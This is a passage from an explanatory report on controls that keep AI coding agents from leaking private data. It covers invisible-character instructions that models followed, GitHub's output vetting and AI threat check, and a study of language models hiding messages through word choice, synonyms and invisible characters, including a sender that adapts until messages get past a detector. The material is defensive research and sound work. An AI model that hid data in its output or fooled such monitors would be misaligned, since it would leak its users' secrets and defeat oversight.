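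The sample was small, and the models are well behind today's best. The packages were also short, with none of the harmless ones longer than 260 lines. An agent's commit may change a few lines of a much larger program, where the reviewer has to understand code outside the commit.

Ryan and colleagues also asked the models to identify what made each of 370 packages malicious. On average, the models recognized data exfiltration in only 35% of the cases where it was present. A model may therefore correctly flag a package as malicious but miss that it exfiltrates data, so the company can't rely on the model's explanation to decide which secrets to replace.

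For familiar kinds of malware, a language model may not be necessary. *MalGuard* (2025) found that simpler machine-learning models could be about as accurate when given a comprehensive set of features. These models are also fast enough to check new releases as they appear, and unlike a language model, they can't follow instructions hidden in the code they check.

### New dependencies and new capabilities

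When an agent adds a dependency, a reviewer can start by checking basic facts such as the package's age and how many people use it. Language models sometimes invent plausible package names, and attackers register those names. *Vibe check your vibe code! Signals for safer dependencies from deps.dev*, by Ringland and Bankova, describes a free Google service that flags known malicious packages. It also flags little-used packages with names very similar to popular ones, although some of these lookalikes are harmless.

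The service also recommends a waiting period before anyone uses a new release. The malicious Nx packages stayed on npm for four hours, so a one-day delay would have avoided them. It wouldn't have avoided XZ Utils, whose first malicious version was about a month old when Freund exposed it. Delays also hold back security fixes, so Google shortens the wait for critical ones.

Reviewers can look at what changed between versions. The package manager Bun can now show source code changes and flag new scripts that run during installation, according to *This week in package management* (2026).

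Another approach is to check what a package can do. Google's *Capslock* (2023) traces function calls from a project's dependencies to operations such as opening files, using the network or running other programs. A package that only formats dates shouldn't need the network. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* recommends taking a closer look whenever a new version gains network access, even if it has no known vulnerability. The original tool is for Go, and there are now related tools for Java and Rust.

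Capability reports miss code that needs no new capability. In *GoLeash*, Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025) added simulated data theft to packages in five Go projects. Capslock flagged 901 of the 1,344 altered packages it could analyze, or 67%. It often missed the theft in packages that already had the necessary access. Its categories are also broad. For example, it counts reading and writing files as the same capability.

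Their own tool, GoLeash, monitors what each package does while the program runs. On the 288 packages that both tools could examine, it caught 284 thefts and Capslock caught 176. But GoLeash can check only code that runs, while Capslock also found thefts in hundreds of packages that the test never used. GoLeash isn't designed to cover tests or build scripts, where an agent's commit could leak a CI server's secrets.

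Harmless updates often need new capabilities too. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023), a study of Node.js packages, found that 14.7% of patch updates (the smallest kind), about 40% of minor updates and 62% of major updates required new ones. A company that investigates every new capability will therefore spend much of its time on ordinary changes.

### Invisible characters

The code a reviewer sees in a file can also differ from the code an analysis tool reads. Unicode, the standard for storing text on computers, includes invisible characters that control the direction of text, which Arabic and Hebrew need. Boucher and Anderson showed in *Trojan Source*, a paper first released in 2021, that an attacker could use these characters to make code appear in a different order from the one the compiler reads. A reviewer could therefore approve code that does something other than what it appears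 to do.

The paper's website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023), recommends that code editors and code hosts display a symbol or warning for such characters, and that programming languages forbid some uses of them.

Later research applied the idea to language models, which can read characters that people can't see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether five models would follow instructions written in invisible characters. Across 8,308 responses, the models followed these instructions far more often when they could use tools. Coding agents nearly always have tools, so a company should check the files its agents read as well as the ones they write.

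*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original text with a cleaned version and raising an alert if the cleaning removed control characters. This check is simpler than most program analysis because it doesn't have to work out what the characters mean. The paper also recommends banning invisible characters near code unless they appear in a visible, escaped form. A company can make exceptions for files such as translations, which may need these characters. The check would also find private data hidden in invisible characters, but not data hidden in ordinary ones.

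### Comparing a release with its source

Reviewing source code is useful only if the published program comes from that code. A build is reproducible if the same source, built with the same tools, always produces an identical file. Anyone with the source can then rebuild the program and compare the result with the published version. If the two differ, someone may have added code during the build.

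Some checks compare a release's files with its source without rebuilding anything. Datadog added one to GuardDog in 2023 for PyPI packages with source on GitHub. A similar comparison could have revealed the extra build script in the XZ release.

A reproducible build can still be unsafe if the compiler, the program that turns source code into an executable, has been altered to insert malicious code. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) describes how to use a second compiler to check that the first one matches its own source. This check helps because developers are much more likely to read the source than the executable. But it doesn't show that the source is safe, since an attacker can write code that looks correct but isn't.

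The same limit applies to an agent's work. If an agent commits a test that prints secrets, every faithful copy will contain that test. A reproducible build would also have included the Claude Code source map if the ordinary build settings created it.

### When almost every commit is harmless

Even an accurate tool can raise mostly false alarms if leaks are rare. Suppose agents write 100,000 commits, of which 10 would leak data. A tool that catches 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless commits would flag 9 leaks and about 1,000 harmless commits.

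- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend about 34 hours finding nine leaks.

In general, if *p* is the share of commits that leak, *r* is the share of leaks the tool catches, and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

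The false-alarm rate in this example would have to be about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless commits, for half the alarms to be real. At the 0.03% rate Datadog reports, there would be about 30 false alarms, so nearly a quarter of the alarms would be real.

The result depends on how common leaks are. If 1,000 of the 100,000 commits leaked data, the original tool would raise 900 true alarms and 990 false ones. GitGuardian's counts suggest that accidental leaks of plain credentials may be about that common. Nobody has measured how often agents write code that would leak data later, so the figure of 10 is only an illustration.

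Combining checks can help or hurt, depending on the rule for combining them. The table assumes that a second check is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. The last row assumes that 5% of commits change build scripts, tests or dependencies, and that those commits contain eight of the 10 leaks.

| What the company flags | Leaks flagged (of 10) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
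|---|---|---|---|
| Anything one check flags | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Anything either check flags | 9.9 | 1,990 | 0.5% |
| Only what both checks flag | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| What one check flags among the riskiest 5% of commits | 7.2 | 50 | 13% |

Real checks rarely make independent errors, so requiring both to agree may be less effective than it looks. Two scanners that look for the same function calls will often be wrong about the same commits. A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as the author's history, which Datadog's check uses. For an agent, that evidence could be its assigned task. For example, code that fixes a settings page has no obvious need to read every environment variable.

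The company can also reduce leaks by limiting what agents may change. Suppose it blocks agents from editing build scripts, tests and dependency lists without approval, and this prevents eight of the 10 leaks. If the tool checked every commit, it would catch 1.8 of the remaining two on average, but still raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 0.2% of its alarms would be real, so it would look worse than before, even though the average number of undetected leaks would fall from one to 0.2. The company should judge its defenses mainly by how many leaks get through.

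Narrow permissions also make strict rules more practical. If the agent may edit only the settings page, the company can reject any new code that makes network requests or reads environment variables. Few fixes to that page would need to do either, so the rule would raise few false alarms, and a person could review the exceptions.

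## How well does checking agent output before release work?

Checks before release can stop plain-text credentials, unapproved links and edits to sensitive files. They are much less reliable at catching private data in a form they weren't designed to detect, so a company protects that data better by keeping it from the agent whenever the task allows.

In output vetting, software holds an agent's proposed changes in a buffer and checks or rewrites them before publishing. A well-documented example is GitHub Agentic Workflows, which entered public preview on June 11 (GitHub, 2026).

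The threat model in GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels, and "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions". Yet in its description of the security architecture, GitHub puts covert-channel attacks out of scope. The two statements are compatible if a pull request counts as a legitimate channel, as it would in Lampson's terms. GitHub checks what the agent puts in the pull request but makes no promise about data hidden in that content.

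### From the agent's request to a draft pull request

Suppose the company assigns the settings-page bug to an agent in this system. The agent can read the repository but can't write to it, and GitHub's design gives it no secrets. It can still use the compilers and other programs on the CI machine, because the system gives it read-only access to that machine's files. The system covers selected folders with empty ones.

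When the fix is ready, the agent asks for a pull request, but the system only records the request. Nothing reaches the repository while the agent is working, whereas GitHub's Copilot cloud agent pushes commits as it works. After the agent stops, the system exports its commits as a patch (a file that lists the changes) and redacts the secrets it recognizes in the agent's output.

An AI model then examines the result for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. The model can see the patch, the agent's other requests and the original task, but it has no permission to change the repository. By default, the system publishes nothing if the model reports a threat or the check breaks down.

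If the change passes, a separate job with write permission counts the requests, cleans their text and confirms the destination. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists default limits of one pull request per run, with up to 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes of changes. The job applies the patch to a new branch and opens a draft pull request, which doesn't start CI automatically.

Each step covers some carriers and leaves others:

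| Step | What it covers | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| No secrets for the agent | Every carrier, as far as those secrets are concerned | Private code and other data the agent can read |
| Buffered writes | Commits and comments that would otherwise appear while the agent works | Anything the later checks miss |
| Limits on kind and number | Extra pull requests, dependency lists, CI settings | Source code, tests and text in the permitted pull request |
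| Removal of links | Links and remote images in descriptions and comments | Addresses in the code itself |
| Removal of secrets | Credentials that the system knows or recognizes | Altered credentials and other private text |
| AI threat check | Suspicious text or code anywhere in the patch | Data that looks like ordinary work |
| Draft pull request without CI | Build logs, and scripts that act when CI runs | Everything people can read, and any later CI run |

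The size limits prevent large volumes of changes, but not small leaks. A patch of 1,024 kilobytes could hold about 26,000 copies of a 40-character access token. The limits also apply to each run separately, so an agent that runs daily gets a new allowance every day.

Limiting which kinds of files the agent can change helps more. By default, the system refuses changes to dependency lists, CI settings, agents' instruction files and any top-level folder whose name starts with a dot. The person who sets up the workflow can allow such changes, send them to a human reviewer, or restrict the agent to a list of named files. The default limits don't cover ordinary tests, so a test that prints the CI server's settings could still reach the pull request and leak them once someone starts CI.

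The text cleaning covers titles, descriptions and comments but leaves code blocks as they are. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* rates the masking of registered secrets as highly effective. It rates the search for credential patterns as "medium", because new formats can get past it. GitHub is rating its own design, and the specification gives no detection rates to support these ratings.

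The AI check can assess whether a change fits the task, which pattern matching can't. But by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so the two may share blind spots, and text that misled the agent could also mislead the check. A company can choose a different engine or add ordinary scanners such as TruffleHog. It can also turn the check off or set it to warn, in which case a suspicious pull request still goes out with a caution attached. This is reasonable in a private repository, where a reviewer can decide what to do, but in a public one the data would be published along with the warning.

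Another protection depends on where the data came from and where it is going, so it has the advantage over a content scan of not needing to recognize the data. By default, the system must keep what an agent has read in private repositories out of public repositories and public logs. GitHub added this kind of exposure to the specification's list of threats in September 2026, after Noma Labs demonstrated it with GitLost. Strict mode, which is on by default, rejects any exception to the rule. If the company turns strict mode off, the system allows exceptions with a warning.

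If a leak gets through anyway, investigators can consult the system's logs of network traffic, tool calls and attempts to read environment variables.

### Detecting hidden data and removing room for it

A detector has to decide whether a particular output contains private data. An active warden instead takes choices away from the agent, so that less data can fit in the output whether or not anyone suspects a leak.

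GitHub's system already prevents the agent from controlling some parts of its output. The workflow's settings determine whether a pull request is a draft, and the agent can't override them. Since August 2026, the specification has also required the system to discard any field the workflow hasn't declared and to choose the names of uploaded files itself. Nobody has to scan those fields and filenames for messages from the agent, because the agent's versions never reach a reader.

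A company could go further and rewrite the code with ordinary development tools. A formatter lays out code in a standard way, erasing the agent's choices of spacing and line breaks. Formatters normally don't change a program's behavior, but the first run on an old file can change hundreds of lines and make the actual fix hard to find.

Removing comments further reduces the room for hidden data, but it also removes explanations that reviewers need. Some comments also have a function, such as giving a license notice or an instruction to another tool. A trusted model that hasn't seen the private data could write new comments from the code, although it might misunderstand the code.

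The publishing job can replace a commit's author, time and message with standard values. The company then loses part of the record of how the change was made, unless it keeps the original values privately.

Dependency files need different treatment. Many projects have a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in a build. The company can discard the agent's lockfile and have a trusted package manager generate a new one from the project's shorter list of dependencies. GitHub's system supports discarding the lockfile, since it can leave chosen files out of the patch. The new lockfile may include a newer package version that breaks the build, and it will still include any package the agent added to that list.

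None of these tools can standardize the design of the fix. The agent can still choose which function to correct the setting in, what order to check for errors in and which test to write. A program that replaced all these choices with a standard version would have to determine which pieces of code behave the same, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for that. Even renaming a function can break other code that calls it.

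Rewriting can still help if it leaves little room for hidden data. For example, if ten choices between two options survive in each commit, a commit can carry at most 10 hidden bits. Leaking a 240-bit token would then take at least 24 commits, and the company could replace the token before then. In practice, the company can't count the surviving choices this precisely.

### Rewriting everything or only what looks suspicious

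Rewriting every output takes time and alters harmless work, so a company might prefer to rewrite only what a detector flags. *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) measured how much less protection this gives than rewriting everything.

In one study, researchers had two small language models write 160 responses on conversational and technical topics, then made versions with hidden messages. One method hid the message in the model's choice of each successive word or word fragment, another in synonyms, and a third in invisible characters. The main comparison covers the 104 responses for which all three methods worked, plus the clean originals.

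Dimgba and Williams tested a detector that scored each text. A small language model reworded the texts that the detector flagged, and a separate filter removed invisible characters. A receiver who knew the method then tried to recover the message. They tried the detector at two settings. The sensitive setting balanced missed messages against false alarms, while the cautious one was meant to flag only 1% of clean responses.

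Every figure in the table is out of 104:

| | Rewrite every response | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean responses changed | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriter was the same throughout. At the cautious setting, it stopped only one message hidden in synonym choices, because the detector flagged only one. That setting stopped exactly half of the 312 hidden messages overall, so an average would conceal the weak result on synonyms.

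A sender who learns which messages get through can also change methods. In a smaller test on 48 responses with the sensitive detector, a sender who switched methods after each failure got 12 messages through in the last round, compared with six for a sender who never switched. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is only weak evidence that switching helps.

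The loss in usefulness is harder to judge. The sensitive setting changed about a third of the clean responses. In the smaller test, the model reworded 16 clean responses. Their similarity to the originals averaged 0.96, where 1 means no change, and the lowest score was 0.92. The same model did the rewording and the scoring, and a response could score high and still have lost a fact.

The synonym messages were only one to four bits long. A message counted as stopped unless the receiver recovered all of it, so parts of the stopped messages may still have gotten through.

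Dimgba and Williams tested text, not code, so their percentages don't predict how well the same approach would protect a commit. Rewording is riskier for code, where changing one word can break a program. However, a company can test rewritten code, and a formatter can standardize its layout without a language model. With either text or code, a rewriter can't help with output the detector lets through.

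### Human review

A human reviewer may notice that a change makes no sense for its task, but few agent-written pull requests seem to get human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% had some human involvement. The true share with human involvement may be higher, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment.

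Human involvement doesn't always include an independent check of the agent's code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which people often steered or supervised the agent instead of inspecting what it wrote.

Agent-written changes may also take more work to review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny or more problems to fix. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that developers are concerned about a growing imbalance between the effort of producing changes and that of reviewing them.

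Reviewers should catch more problems when changes are smaller. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), earlier research found that the size of a change and how widely it is spread across files affect how well reviewers detect defects. GitHub's default limit of 100 files is far too high to keep a change easy to review, so a company that relies on human reviewers should set a lower one.

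Software can also help reviewers decide where to look. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent-written pull requests merged instantly, while others led to long exchanges that the agent sometimes abandoned. Its model used simple facts, such as file types and the size of the change, to predict which pull requests would take the most effort to review. Reviewing the 20% with the highest predictions would cover 69% of the high-effort pull requests.

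Prioritizing changes by the effort needed to review them helps manage workload, but effort is a poor guide to the risk of a leak. A one-line commit that adds a password may look easy to approve. A company would do better to send reviewers the changes that touch tests, build scripts or code that reads environment variables.

No one seems to have published how often human reviewers miss leaks, or defects in general, in agent-written pull requests. The review figures therefore show how much attention these changes get, but not how much protection that attention provides. In GitHub's system, reviewers normally see a pull request after the system has published it, so in a public repository they can prevent the merge but not the exposure of any data in the pull request.

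### Keeping private data from the agent

Scanners, rewriters and reviewers all have to find or remove private data that is already in the output. Withholding the database password from the agent avoids that problem and satisfies noninterference (the output does not depend on the password), as long as nothing else the agent can read depends on the password.

Agents are less useful without secrets, and GitHub describes withholding them as involving a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility". In the running example, the agent could repair the settings page but couldn't run the tests that log in to the database. A CI server would have to run those tests after someone approved the change, and the agent might need another session to fix any failure.

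A coding agent also needs source code and often realistic test data, both of which may be private. Even if a company hides its passwords, it has to let the agent read the program it wants repaired. Companies have three partial solutions to this problem.

Using short-lived credentials limits how long a leaked one remains useful. GitHub can give the publishing job a temporary token with only the permissions that job needs. For workflows that run Claude, GitHub also supports workload identity federation, in which a job proves its identity and receives temporary access instead of using a stored key. But a thief may use a credential before it expires, and expiry doesn't protect leaked source code or customer records.

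Synthetic data lets the agent run tests without real customer records. An invented account with one saved setting would probably be enough to reproduce the settings-page bug. Synthetic data works less well if a bug appears only with a particular customer's data. The company also has to create the records carefully, because data made by altering real records can retain details that identify someone.

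The best way to protect source code is usually to keep the agent's output private. If an agent works in a private repository and its pull request stays there, the readers already have access to the code, so copying part of it into a comment reveals nothing new. More generally, an agent should be able to read only what everyone who can see its output is allowed to read. This rule also applies within a company, since employees with access to the code may not be allowed to see customer records.

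The web application in the running example has a public repository. The company could have the agent work in a private copy and move only approved changes to the public one. Secret scanning, rewriting and human review would then happen before outsiders could see the work. The company would still have to check what it moves, including the commit history, and inspect any finished package before release.
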